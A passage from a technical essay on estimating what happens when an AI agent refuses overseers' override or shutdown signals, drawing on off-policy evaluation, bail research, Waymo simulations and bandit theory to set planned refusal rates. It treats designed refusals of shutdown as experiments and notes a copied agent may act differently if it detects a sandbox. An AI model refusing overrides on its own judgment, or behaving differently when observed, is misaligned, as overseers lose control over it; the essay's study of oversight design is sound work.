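| Steepness limit of 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.63 |
| Straight line | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| *Truth after the collapse* | *0.05* | *0.49* |

The line and both steepness limits are wrong at severity 0.9 and on average. The range and monotonicity bounds still hold, because neither limits how badly refusing can turn out. If the outcome had jumped to 0.95 instead, monotonicity would have failed too, and only the range bound would have held.

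A doubly robust estimate doesn't protect against this. *DOLCE* explains that the estimate's bias where the two policies don't overlap depends on the model's error there, since no real result is available to correct the prediction. The line is too high by 0.15 on average above severity 0.6, so the estimate for all overrides is too high by 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. Ordinary importance weighting gives 0.39 if it skips the situations without refusals, because skipping them scores them all as 0.

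*DOLCE*'s method is meant to restore overlap by using the agent's situation at an earlier time. An agent about to delete a database never refuses an override, but ten minutes earlier its job may have looked like many others, some of which later received routine overrides that the agent did refuse. The method calculates importance weights from the earlier situation and uses those refusals to correct the model. The correction is right on average if the model's error depends only on the earlier situation and the action, not on what happened in between. If the model's estimate is too high by 0.05 for routine overrides and by 0.30 for serious ones that began the same way, a correction learned from the routine ones removes only 0.05, so the estimate for serious overrides is still too high by 0.25.

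### Extrapolation in deep Q-learning

A neural network trained by Q-learning extrapolates by default, because it produces a value for every action in every situation, including actions that never appear in the data. Each update uses the highest of these values, so an overestimate for an untried action spreads to the situations that lead to it.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this *extrapolation error*. Using only recorded data, they trained DDPG, a standard algorithm of the time, to move a simulated one-legged robot. In one test, one copy of the algorithm chose the actions that produced the data, and a second copy learned from the same data. The second copy performed much worse in every trial. In another test, the data came from an expert. The algorithm soon began to select actions the expert had not taken, because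 it had overestimated their value, and its estimates diverged.

Taking the maximum favours overestimates, even though individual errors can go either way. Suppose an agent at severity 0.9 has ten ways of carrying on, each truly worth 0.35, and its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 0.81, which is more than the 0.80 from obeying, although every way of carrying on is actually worth far less.

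Fujimoto and colleagues point out that an agent learning from fixed data cannot try the action and correct such an overestimate. An agent that always obeys likewise cannot correct an overestimate of the value of refusing, because it never refuses, even if it keeps collecting other data for years.

Other work from 2019 reported the same weakness. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* traced instability to updates that rely on the values of actions outside the data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* found that, on Atari games, existing algorithms mostly did worse than the policy that had collected the data, and that the strongest had stable value estimates.

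Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, BCQ, considers only actions similar to those in the data. It matched or beat the policy that had produced the data in every task they tried. They also prove that, in an environment without randomness, an analyst can evaluate a policy without extrapolation error exactly when the policy takes only recorded actions. If the agent has always obeyed overrides, this restriction makes it keep obeying. The restriction also rules out evaluating the policy the overseer is asking about, which always refuses.

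### Pessimistic estimates

BCQ also makes its value estimates pessimistic. It trains two networks and combines their predictions, giving more weight to the lower one:

$$\lambda \min(Q_1, Q_2) + (1 - \lambda)\max(Q_1, Q_2)$$

The two networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar situations, so these get lower values. If they predict 0.2 and 0.9 for refusing at severity 0.9, and λ = 0.75, the combined value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.375. An agent that compares this with 0.80 for obeying will obey, whereas an agent that used the higher prediction would refuse. But two networks trained on the same log may extrapolate to the same wrong value, in which case using the lower prediction doesn't help. A more cautious designer could give the agent the lower bound that follows from a stated assumption, such as 0.20 for a steepness limit of 1.

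Pessimism about refusal therefore makes an agent more likely to obey if it decides by comparing predicted rewards. This pessimism can still distort other choices, such as whether the warehouse robot goes outside when it might rain.

The overseer can't also use the lower bound to judge the override. At severity 0.9, the bound is 0.20 whether the true value is 0.05, 0.35 or 0.80. Subtracting it from 0.80 would show an improvement of 0.60 in all three cases, even though the override achieved nothing in the last. If every estimate of the outcome of refusal is deliberately low, nearly every override will seem to have helped.

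An overseer needs both ends of the range to make a reasonable decision, but doesn't need to narrow it to a single number. Manski recommends *minimax regret*, which means choosing the action whose largest possible loss, compared with the best action, is smallest. If refusing at severity 0.9 could be worth anything from 0 to 1, obeying loses at most 0.20 and refusing loses up to 0.80. Sending the override is the better choice under this rule, though the overseer still doesn't know whether it improved the result.

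### Checking an extrapolation

The company can test its assumptions by hiding some of the refusals it already has, predicting their outcomes from the rest, and comparing the predictions with what happened. It should hide the most severe refusals, because hiding a random sample would only test predictions between known points. The gap in severity between the remaining refusals and the predicted outcome should also be as wide as the real one. For example, to imitate the step from severity 0.6 to 0.9, the company could hide all refusals above 0.3 and predict the outcome at 0.6.

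The outcome at severity 0.3 is 0.65, so a steepness limit of 0.5 predicts an outcome between 0.50 and 0.80 at severity 0.6, and the straight line predicts 0.50. The actual outcome is 0.50, so both assumptions pass. They would also pass if outcomes fell sharply above severity 0.8. A failed test is good evidence against an assumption, but a pass shows only that the assumption held over the range where the company was willing to let overrides fail. The test also needs enough hidden refusals. With 100 hidden refusals near severity 0.6, the standard error is 0.05, and prediction errors smaller than about 0.1 would be hard to notice.

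Khan and colleagues ran a test of this kind on visits to Yahoo's front page, where the site had chosen articles at random. They discarded data to imitate a policy that never showed certain articles to users who seemed unlikely to click, then tried to predict the click rate of policies that showed those articles more widely. A fitted model overestimated the click rate, and the error grew with the number of visits it had to extrapolate to. With a steepness limit of L = 1, the bounds were 74% to 92% narrower than those from the range alone. At the larger limits they tried, the bounds consistently overlapped the 95% interval from the random data.

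They advise against committing to one value of L. The steepest slope in the fitted model gives a minimum for L, but outcomes may change faster where the log has no refusals. They suggest deciding what the policy has to achieve, then finding the largest L at which the bounds still guarantee it. For one of the Yahoo policies, the bounds guaranteed a click rate of at least 4.5% as long as L was at most 0.5. People who know the site can then debate whether that limit is plausible.

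*A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (Ma, Huang and Namkoong, 2025) turns this into a full procedure. It criticises Khan and colleagues' bounds for depending on how well the model fits where overlap holds, which is a particular problem in small samples. Its method uses an ordinary interval where there is enough overlap and a worst-case interval elsewhere. The worst-case interval allows for noise in the results and for every outcome function within the steepness limit L. If both are 97.5% intervals, adding their lower ends and their upper ends gives a 95% interval for the whole effect. The analyst raises L until the conclusion changes, then compares that value with the slopes between pairs of cases in the region with good overlap.

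Ma and colleagues tested their method on 539 people from an experiment in Pennsylvania that paid unemployed workers a bonus for finding a job. They knew the approximate effect because the experiment was randomised. They then drew samples in which people with extreme predicted effects had very uneven chances of appearing in the two treatment groups. As overlap got worse, the usual trimmed estimate increasingly missed the true effect. The worst-case interval contained the effect in the poorly covered group when they set L from the 80th percentile of observed slopes. In a separate simulation, L was about 5 at the 80th percentile and 14 at the 95th, and they needed the higher value to get reliable intervals, so no single percentile is safe for every dataset.

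For the programming company, refusing at severity 0.9 has an average outcome of at most 0.50 + 0.3L. This reaches the 0.80 from obeying when L = 1, so the company can report that obeying is better there unless outcomes change more than twice as fast as anywhere in its log. To also claim that refusing there is tolerable, with an average outcome of at least 0.30, the company needs 0.50 − 0.3L to stay above that figure, which holds only up to L = 0.67. If the average outcome of refusing collapsed to 0.05, this second claim would be false, although obeying would still be better.

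## Learning about refusal while the agent always obeys

Extrapolating from severity 0.6 to severity 0.9 requires refusals at severity 0.6. A company whose agent obeys every override has no refusals, so it needs other evidence about what happens when the agent carries on with a job. It could use jobs that nobody interrupted, overrides that never reached the agent, disagreements between overseers, or simulations. All of these let the agent keep obeying, but each requires an assumption that randomly assigned refusals would not.

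### Situations where no override came

An agent carries on whenever nobody tells it to stop, so examples of carrying on are plentiful, and Hudson uses them in training. When no override arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same results, so one observation can update the estimated value of both. In the fruit-picking experiment, Hudson first trained the agent without any overrides and reinforced accepting and refusing equally, so the agent learned the value of refusing before it received an override.

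This is sound in Hudson's grids because signals come at random, so the 10% of supervised fruits that trigger no signal are otherwise like the rest. But human overseers send overrides for reasons, and the log may not include those reasons.

Suppose the programming company's log contains 1,000 situations that look alike. In 100 of them, the agent is about to do something hazardous and would fail if it carried on. In the other 900, it would succeed. The overseer can see things that the log leaves out, and overrides the agent in 90 of the hazardous situations and 45 of the safe ones.

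| | Hazardous | Safe | Carrying on would succeed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| Left alone | 10 | 855 | 98.8% |
| All situations | 100 | 900 | 90% |

The agent obeyed all 135 overrides, so the log shows the result of carrying on only in the 865 situations left alone, where it succeeded 98.8% of the time. In the overridden situations, carrying on would have succeeded only 33% of the time. If obeying leads to a good result 80% of the time, an analyst who applied the 98.8% figure to those situations would conclude that the overrides lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, when they raised it by 47. A more perceptive overseer would make this error larger.

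More jobs of the same kind don't fix this, but better records might. If the log included whatever the overseer saw, the analyst could separate the hazardous situations from the safe ones and find that carrying on failed in all ten hazardous situations where the overseer didn't intervene. However, if the overseer had caught all 100 hazardous situations, there would be no such examples.

Researchers who study bail have the same difficulty. When a judge releases a defendant before trial, they can find out whether the defendant returns to court, but they can't find out whether a detained defendant would have. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) points out that judges probably rely partly on information missing from the data, and that ignoring this information can badly bias a model. The paper therefore allows for an unrecorded factor that affects both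 the judge's decision and the outcome.

The company can do something similar with its own log. Let Γ be the odds of an override in a hazardous situation divided by the odds in a safe one. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\text{odds of failure if overridden} = \Gamma \times \text{odds of failure if left alone}$$

where the left side means the odds that carrying on would have failed in the overridden situations. The odds among those left alone are 10 to 855. If Γ = 1, the overseer can't tell the two kinds apart, and carrying on would have failed in 1.2% of the overridden situations. If Γ = 10, it would have failed in 10.5%. In this example Γ is (90/10)/(45/855) = 171, which gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67%.

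The company can't calculate Γ from the log, but it can work out how large Γ would have to be for the overrides to have helped. Obeying fails 20% of the time, so Γ has to be above about 21. The company could also measure Γ by planting known hazards in test jobs. An overseer who stops 90% of the planted hazards and 5% of the safe jobs has a Γ of 171. This estimate assumes overseers notice real hazards as often as planted ones.

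### Overrides withheld before they reach the agent

Hidden reasons stop mattering if chance decides whether an override arrives. The company could send the overseer's overrides to the agent through a relay that drops 1% of them at random and records which ones. The agent would still obey every override it received. The dropped overrides would be a random sample of all overrides, so in the example above, carrying on would succeed in about 33% of them, the correct figure.

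Unlike planned refusals inside the agent, this method never has the agent practise ignoring a signal during training, so the agent can't pick up the habit.

For the person pressing the button, a withheld override is no different from a planned refusal, and ε is again 1%. About 67 of every 100 jobs with a withheld override would fail, compared with about 20 if the agent had stopped. Planned refusals at the same rate would do the same harm if the agent carried on in the same way.

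After a planned refusal, the agent might not carry on as it would have without the signal, because it knows that somebody wanted it to stop. A programming agent might make a backup before continuing, which would make refusing look safer than never receiving the signal. Withholding the override comes closer to showing what happens without a signal, though the overseer may still react to seeing the agent carry on. If the overseer presses the button again and the relay lets the second signal through, the company learns only about the effects of a short delay.

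### Overseers with different thresholds

Some overseers interrupt more readily than others, and the company can use this variation without dropping any signals. The method comes from research on *selective labels*, which are outcomes people can observe only after certain decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as its example but notes that the problem is widespread, especially where an earlier decision screens people in or out.

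Judges differ in strictness, which *The causal impact of bail on case outcomes for indigent defendants* (2017) measures by how often a judge releases people without bail for a given type of crime, relative to other judges in the region. If courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random, strict and lenient judges see the same mix of people, so differences in what happens afterwards come from the judges. This near-random assignment then partly determines who is released without bail.

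Suppose the company assigns similar situations at random to three overseers. They override 30%, 20% and 10% of them, and see harm in 2%, 4% and 6%, counting all the situations each overseer handled. Assume for simplicity that stopping the agent is always harmless. Each additional 10 percentage points of overrides then prevents 2 points of harm, so about 20% of the situations that one overseer stops and the next lets through would have ended in harm. To find out what would happen if the agent refused every override, the company can extend the line to zero:

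$$h(p) = 0.08 - 0.2p$$

Here p is the share of situations that an overseer overrides, and h is the share that end in harm. With no overrides, the line gives h = 8%.

This answer depends on several assumptions:

- The overseers see the same mix of situations. This fails if the company sends its riskiest jobs to its most careful overseer.
- They affect the results only through their overrides. A strict overseer who also writes clearer instructions would break this assumption.
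- A stricter overseer stops everything that a more lenient one would stop, plus some more. If the lenient overseer is simply worse at spotting hazards, the difference in harm reflects skill as well as strictness.
- The line stays straight all the way to zero.

The last is the hardest to believe. The situations that even the most lenient overseer stops are presumably the most dangerous ones. If 60% of them would have ended in harm, the total without overrides would be 6% + 0.6 × 10% = 12%. If the company assumes only that they are at least as dangerous as the extra situations that the next most lenient overseer stops, the total lies between 8% and 16%, and the straight line gives the lowest figure in that range. Even if the line really is straight, sampling error with 1,000 situations per overseer gives the 8% a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points.

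Bail researchers often avoid this extrapolation by asking what would happen if judges detained *more* people. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), earlier work used a method called *contraction* to show that algorithms can outperform some judges at reducing reoffending. Contraction starts with the people a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known. The algorithm then detains the riskiest of them until as many people are detained as under a stricter judge.

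The company could do this with its most lenient overseer, who let 900 of 1,000 situations go ahead and saw harm in 60 of them. Suppose a computer model picks 100 of those 900 to stop, and 30 of the 100 had ended in harm. Together, the overseer and the model would override 20% of situations and see harm in 3%, compared with 4% for the human overseer who overrides as many. But contraction can only add overrides. The company can't use it to learn what would have happened in the 100 situations that the lenient overseer stopped, which is what it needs to know.

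Some situations are so alarming that every overseer would step in, such as when the agent is about to delete a customer's database. The bail equivalent in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) is a defendant whom the law makes ineligible for release. Because overseers all act the same way in these situations, comparing them gives no information about such cases. One approach is to treat the agreement as evidence that the outcome would have been bad. When decision-makers consistently reject a type of case, the analyst fills in a bad outcome for it.

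That may be sensible when training a model to recognise danger, but it is useless for checking whether the overrides were right, because it assumes they were. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) concludes that every method for filling in such outcomes relies on unverifiable assumptions.

### Simulating what would have followed

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published figures from simulations of this kind. During testing, a trained operator sits in the driver's seat and can take over at any time. The car never refuses this override. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) uses simulations to estimate whether the car would have crashed if the operator had not taken over. It covers 6.1 million miles of driving with operators around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019.

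Schwall and colleagues started from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with its sensor recordings. They then ran the software version that had been driving the car that day and checked whether the car's simulated path overlapped with anyone else's recorded path. An overlap didn't necessarily mean a crash. Suppose the software would have slowed for a pedestrian, but the operator took over and kept going. The car behind had no reason to brake in real life, so its recorded path might run through the slower simulated car. In such cases, they replaced the other driver's recorded path with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid collisions.

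Fewer than 0.1% of takeovers, 27 in all, led to simulated contact. Two more were followed by real collisions that would have been moderately worse without the takeover, so Schwall and colleagues counted 29 simulated contacts. They also counted 18 actual contacts, one of which happened during a further 65,000 miles with no operator in the car. They expected none of the 47 to cause severe injuries, although five of the simulated ones would probably have set off an airbag. In one of those five, a driver was coming the wrong way at night. The simulated Waymo car braked to a halt, and the other car hit it at 29 mph.

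That result depends on a guess about the other driver. Schwall and colleagues assumed that this driver was badly impaired or tired, and so unlikely to swerve. They call their simulations informative but not definitive. They say that some simulated crashes might never have happened, and that some takeovers without a simulated crash might have ended in one if another driver had been distracted. Their method is more likely to catch false crashes than missed ones, because they apply the model of human reactions only when the paths overlap.

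The 6.1 million miles driven are also too few to learn much about severe crashes. None occurred, which by the rule of three excludes only rates above about one per two million miles.

Simulating a few seconds is easier to defend than simulating a whole trip, because the real software was driving the real car until the operator stepped in (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*). Waymo also uses a closed course to check details such as whether the simulated car brakes as hard as the real one.

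*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a fuller check. Before starting a driverless service, Waymo runs about 70 scenarios both in simulation and on a test track, with soft dummies as pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator has to produce at least as many collisions as the track, and in most runs the simulated car has to be level with or ahead of the real one. This tests the car's behaviour but not the model of how other people react, since dummies don't react. A simulator that errs towards collisions suits a safety test, but it would make takeovers look more useful than they were.

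The same paper reviews 419 simulated post-takeover collisions in which the car was responding to someone else's action. Waymo's library of test scenarios didn't cover 106 of them (25%), including 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways in ways the library hadn't included. Waymo would have missed these collisions if it had simulated only the hazards its engineers had thought of, so a company that wants to simulate refusals should start from real overrides.

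Newer simulators use *world models*, neural networks that generate what a car's sensors would record as a scene unfolds. Waymo (2026) announced one built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Waymo's model can replay a recorded drive along a different route, or show whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. The announcement gives no figures for how often these simulated results are right.

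Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, found a serious problem with the usual way of asking these models "what if". Let H be the recording up to the moment when the actions diverge, F⁺ the recording of what actually happened next, and a′ the alternative action. The question and the usual answer are then different quantities:

$$p(Y_{a'} \mid H, F^{+}) \quad \text{and} \quad p(Y \mid H, a')$$

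The first is what would have happened on this particular occasion, and the second is what tends to happen after a history like this one. Suppose a car pulled out of a side street just after the moment of divergence. It would have done so whether the camera car braked or accelerated, but a model given only H lacks the information to predict it.

Zhang and colleagues measured this in a driving simulator, where they could rerun the same second of traffic with a different action. They scored each prediction from 0, if it matched a rerun without the event, to 1, if it matched the true rerun. Across 186 cases, two publicly available world models scored between 0.24 and 0.38 overall. Giving the same models the visual evidence from F⁺, adjusted to the new camera position, raised the scores to between 0.64 and 0.70. The test covered only one second, and the other vehicles followed fixed scripts. Over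 a longer period, other drivers would react, and the recording of what they actually did would be a poorer guide.

The same problem affects averages over many overrides. Hazards are present in about 10% of the 1,000 situations that look alike, so a simulator that starts from the logged details would put a hazard in about 10% of its runs. Among the situations that were overridden, the true share is 67%. Even a perfect model of the world would give the wrong answer if it left out what the overseer saw, or the fact that the overseer sent an override.

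A programming agent and its environment are easier to copy than a street full of drivers. When an override arrives, the real agent stops. The company can then copy the files, the database and the agent's memory into a sandbox, where commands can't affect real systems, and let the copy continue the job. If the hazard is in those files, the copy contains it too, even if nobody wrote it down. The company could run all 135 overridden jobs this way, ten times each if it wanted to know how much the results vary.

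The sandbox has to include everything that affects the result, which is difficult if the job involves live payments or colleagues who answer messages. The copied agent also has to behave as it would outside the sandbox, which it may not do if it can tell where it is. The company can test both conditions by copying uninterrupted jobs and comparing the sandbox results with the real ones. But nearly all of those jobs are safe, so a sandbox that reproduces them well could still be wrong about hazardous ones. Testing the sandbox on hazardous jobs would require some real refusals.

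### Using randomness from after the decision

Importance weighting fails when the logging policy always does the same thing, but a method for ranking systems gets around this in one setting. Shopping and video sites often show a given user the same list every time, so their logs contain no random choices by the site. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, use the randomness of the user's clicks instead. They weight each result by how likely the user is to click the item under the new ranking, compared with the old one:

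$$w(x, a) = \frac{p_c(x, a, \pi)}{p_c(x, a, \pi_0)}$$

Here p_c is the probability that user x clicks item a, π is the new policy, and π₀ is the policy that produced the log. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of clicking a product under the old ranking and a 48% chance under the new one. A purchase that follows a click on that product gets a weight of 0.48/0.20 = 2.4, even though the site has never shown anyone the new ranking.

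Tanaka and colleagues prove that if the click probabilities are known, the estimate is right on average under two conditions. First, any item that the user might click under the new ranking must have had some chance of a click under the old one. Second, what happens after the click, such as whether the user buys the product, must depend on the user and the product but not on the rest of the list.

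In simulations where the site always showed the same list, the method had a much smaller error than three standard forms of importance weighting, even when the second condition failed. It did less well on data from a video app when both the old and new rankings were fixed. Each list showed six of ten videos, so the other four could not be clicked. The method still beat the alternatives, but a noticeable bias remained.

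The programming agent has no equivalent of a click. Once it obeys a shutdown, its chance of finishing the job is zero, so the method would have to divide by zero, just as it would if ε were 0. The method could help only if some random event still let the agent continue for a while after the override.

Transmission delays are one possible way to learn about refusal while the agent always obeys. Suppose a shutdown signal takes between one and ten seconds to reach the warehouse robot, and the length of the delay is unrelated to the weather or the robot's state. The robot obeys every signal as soon as it arrives, but the trips with long delays still show how up to ten seconds of driving through the rain affects the motors. They don't show the effect of driving for longer.

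## Choosing the refusal rate

Designers can answer some questions only by using planned refusals, because simulations and transmission delays leave those questions open. A designer who wants the answers has to decide how often the agent should refuse.

### How many refusals an answer takes

After n overrides at a constant refusal rate, the direct estimate has a standard error s of about σ/√(nε). Rearranging this gives the number of refusals needed for a chosen standard error:

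$$n\varepsilon = \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}$$

The right-hand side does not contain ε. If σ = 0.5 and the programming company wants s = 0.05, it needs 0.25/0.0025 = 100 refusals whether its agent refuses one override in ten or one in ten thousand, but collecting them takes longer at the lower rate.

Lowering ε therefore doesn't make the estimate safer to obtain. If each refusal does the same harm on average, 100 refusals do as much total harm over 10,000 overrides as over 100,000. But spreading them out gives the company more time to investigate a bad result before the next refusal, and to stop if necessary.

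Engineers already classify industrial safety functions, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, by how often they fail. The international standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, each ten times stricter than the one below. For functions needed at most once a year, the levels limit the probability that the function fails dangerously when needed. A guide by the equipment manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs restates level 1 as at most one dangerous failure in 10 demands, and level 2 as at most one in 100. The next table applies these levels to an agent, treating every refusal as a dangerous failure and assuming no unplanned failures.

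| Refusal rate ε | Overrides needed for 100 refusals | Safety integrity level (low demand) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | None (level 1 requires a rate below 10%) |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 1 million | 3 |
| 0.001% | 10 million | 4 |

Most agents would receive overrides far more than once a year. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that a frequently used function must meet a limit on dangerous failures per hour instead. Level 1 then requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours. An agent that receives one override a day would need a refusal rate below 0.024%. At that rate, a single agent would take more than 1,100 years to produce 100 refusals, and a thousand agents would take about 14 months.

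A low failure rate isn't enough to earn a level, because the standard also has requirements for hardware redundancy and for how engineers develop the system. The details may change soon, since a third edition should appear in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*.

### When old data stop counting

Waiting helps only if old refusals still describe the current agent. Suppose the company updates its agent so often that only the last 50,000 overrides are relevant. At ε = 0.1%, they include about 50 refusals, which gives a standard error of 0.5/√50 ≈ 0.07. The error stays there however long the company waits, because each new refusal replaces an old one. To reach 0.05, the company would have to raise ε to 0.2%. At ε = 0.01%, it would have about five relevant refusals and a standard error of 0.22.

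Data usually lose relevance gradually. Suppose the outcome of refusing improves by a small amount δ with each override, and the company averages the refusals among its last W overrides. On average those refusals are W/2 overrides old, so the estimate is too low by δW/2. Its mean squared error is about

$$\left(\frac{\delta W}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{W\varepsilon}$$

The best choice of W, (2σ²/(δ²ε))^(1/3), balances having too few refusals against including too many old ones. If the outcome improves by 0.1 every 100,000 overrides, δ is one millionth. At ε = 1%, the company should then use the last 37,000 overrides, which gives a typical error of 0.03. It should use 79,000 at ε = 0.1% and 171,000 at ε = 0.01%, with typical errors of 0.07 and 0.15. Each tenfold cut in the refusal rate roughly doubles the smallest error that this kind of average can reach.

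Running more copies of the agent lets the company use a lower refusal rate, because more overrides occur between updates. With ten times as many copies, it can collect the same number of refusals per version at a tenth of the rate.

### Weighing harm against accuracy

So far the company has simply picked a standard error. It can instead work out how much accuracy is worth paying for. Let D be the average harm from a refusal and L the cost of error in the estimate, per unit of squared error. With K refusals, the expected total cost is

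$$C(K) = DK + \frac{L\sigma^2}{K}$$

The slope of this curve is D − Lσ²/K², which is zero at

$$K^* = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{L}{D}}$$

Squared error is a reasonable measure when the company uses the estimate to adjust something, such as how readily its overseers interrupt. Being slightly off the best setting does very little harm, and being twice as far off does about four times as much.

Suppose a refusal does $100 of harm on average and L is $4 million, so an error of 0.05 costs $10,000. The best number of refusals, K, is 0.5 × √40,000 = 100. These refusals do $10,000 of harm, and the remaining error costs another $10,000. The two costs are always equal at the best K. If each refusal did $10,000 of harm, the best K would be 10 and the total cost would be $200,000.

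D depends on the outcome of refusing, which is what the company is trying to find out, but a rough estimate is often good enough. If the company's estimate of D is four times too high, it makes half as many refusals as it should, which raises the total cost by only 25%. An estimate that is 10,000 times too low leads to 100 times too many refusals and about 50 times the cost, and a company could easily make an error that large by overlooking a rare disaster. If one refusal in a thousand deletes a database worth $10 million, that alone adds $10,000 to D. The company would then need about 10 refusals instead of 100, but 10 refusals without a disaster would rule out only disaster rates above about 26%, so it would have to estimate D mostly from other sources.

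When D is catastrophic, K\* falls below one and the company should plan no refusals. The average outcome lies between 0 and 1, so a guess of 0.5 is wrong by at most 0.5, which costs at most 0.5² × $4 million = $1 million. A refusal that does more harm than this isn't worth making, even if it reveals the answer exactly. The limit drops if the company can confidently narrow the range. If the outcome lies between 0.20 and 0.50, for example, a guess of 0.35 is wrong by at most 0.15 and costs at most $90,000.

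Other evidence also reduces the number of refusals needed. If the company has a separate, unbiased estimate from a simulator that is as accurate as K₀ refusals, combining it with K real refusals gives a variance of σ²/(K + K₀), and the best number of real refusals becomes σ√(L/D) − K₀. In the first example, a simulator as accurate as 40 refusals reduces the number from 100 to 60. If each refusal costs $10,000, the formula gives a negative number, so the company should rely on the simulator alone. But a simulator with an unknown bias can't replace refusals in this way, however many times the company runs it.

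The same calculation can be used to set different refusal rates for different kinds of override. If the company wants an accurate average over all of them, the best refusal rate for each kind is proportional to σ/√D. With equal noise, an override whose refusal does 100 times as much harm should be refused a tenth as often. The rates used earlier, 1% for routine overrides and 0.01% for serious ones, would be in the right proportion if refusing a serious override did 10,000 times as much harm as refusing a routine one.

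### Regret and estimation error

Researchers study a similar trade-off in multi-armed bandits, problems in which an experimenter repeatedly chooses between actions whose average rewards are unknown. They measure harm by *regret*, the total reward lost by not choosing the best action every time. If obeying is best and refusing earns 0.3 less on average, 100 refusals add up to a regret of 30.

Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, look for designs that are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other design can reduce the regret without increasing the estimation error, or the reverse. The paper gives a condition that holds exactly when a design is Pareto optimal, and a design that an experimenter can adjust to reach different optimal trade-offs between regret and error.

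In *Pricing Experimental Design*, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023) consider a seller who varies a price to learn how demand responds. They prove that the squared error multiplied by the expected regret can't fall below a fixed constant in the worst case, however long the experiment lasts. Planned refusals involve the same trade-off. With K refusals, the regret is DK and the squared error is σ²/K, so their product is Dσ² whatever K is. For example, if D = 0.3 and σ = 0.5, 100 refusals give 30 × 0.0025 = 0.075, and 400 refusals give 120 × 0.000625 = 0.075.

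The frontier describes how regret and error change with the length of an experiment, usually ignoring constant factors. Xie, Cao and Xu (2026) call this standard practice in *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design*. But two designs may then count as having the same regret even if one always makes ten times as many refusals as the other, and a company would care a lot about that difference.

Lin, Ham and Bojinov (2026), in *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling*, give a formula that includes the constants. They minimise a weighted sum of the typical error, with weight λ, and the average regret per trial, with weight 1 − λ. If the worse action earns Δ less than the best one, its best share of N trials in a long experiment is about

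$$\left(\frac{\lambda\sigma}{2(1-\lambda)\Delta}\right)^{2/3} N^{-1/3}$$

For λ = 0.5, σ = 0.5, Δ = 0.3 and a million overrides, this gives a refusal rate of about 0.9%, or some 8,900 refusals. The number of refusals grows as N^(2/3), whereas K\* does not depend on N. They differ because Lin and colleagues count regret *per trial*, so each refusal matters less in a longer experiment. That makes sense if the estimate from a longer experiment will guide more decisions. Otherwise, the hundredth deleted database is as bad as the first, and the company should count total harm.

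Lin and colleagues don't assume that the experimenter knows σ and Δ in advance. At trial t, one of their methods explores at random with probability proportional to 1/t^(1/3), and otherwise follows an ordinary regret-minimising algorithm. In the long run, its combined loss shrinks at the same rate as the best fixed allocation's.

A regret-minimising algorithm alone would not give the company enough data. Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference*, note that these algorithms let the probability of choosing worse actions vanish, which may violate overlap. They also mention work suggesting that regret and error can both be as low as possible if situations are varied enough. This is plausible when each action is best in some situations, because the algorithm then tries both without deliberate exploration. But for an agent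 that should obey every override, refusing is never the preferred action.

Worst-case results can also be too pessimistic. In *Beyond ATE*, Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi (2025) work out the frontier for each problem and find that a design can often achieve both lower regret and better accuracy than the worst-case design. Like Khan and colleagues' bounds, their analysis assumes a limit on how steeply outcomes change between situations. They show that the usual extremes, a trial with fixed probabilities and an algorithm that only minimises regret, are both worse than necessary.

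They also prove that every design on their frontier leads to an equally good final policy, to within the precision of the theory. An experimenter who only needs to choose the better action can therefore keep regret low during the experiment. Likewise, a company that only needs to know whether obeying an override is better than refusing it needs few refusals. If obeying is worth 0.80 and refusing 0.50, about 11 refusals give a standard error of 0.15, which is half the difference. The company needs 100 refusals only if it wants to estimate the difference to within 0.05.

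Other extensions of the theory deal with practical complications:

- **Reviewing the rate occasionally.** The 2025 journal version of *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design* covers experiments that run in a few batches, as a company's would if it reviewed the refusal rate once a month. It also allows the baseline reward to change arbitrarily, as long as the differences between actions stay stable.
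- **Agents that affect each other.** If many copies of an agent share a database, one refusal can spoil other agents' jobs. Zhang and Wang extend the frontier to networks where one unit's treatment affects its neighbours.
- **Checking after every refusal.** An ordinary 95% interval misses the truth too often if the company keeps checking it and stops when it likes the result. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference*, provide intervals for large samples that remain valid whenever the experimenter checks.
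- **More detailed results.** Xie and colleagues study choices that combine several actions. Seeing the reward from each action, and not just the total, gives more accurate estimates with regret of the same order. A company might likewise learn more from each refusal by recording every test result separately.

### Where regret is a poor measure of harm

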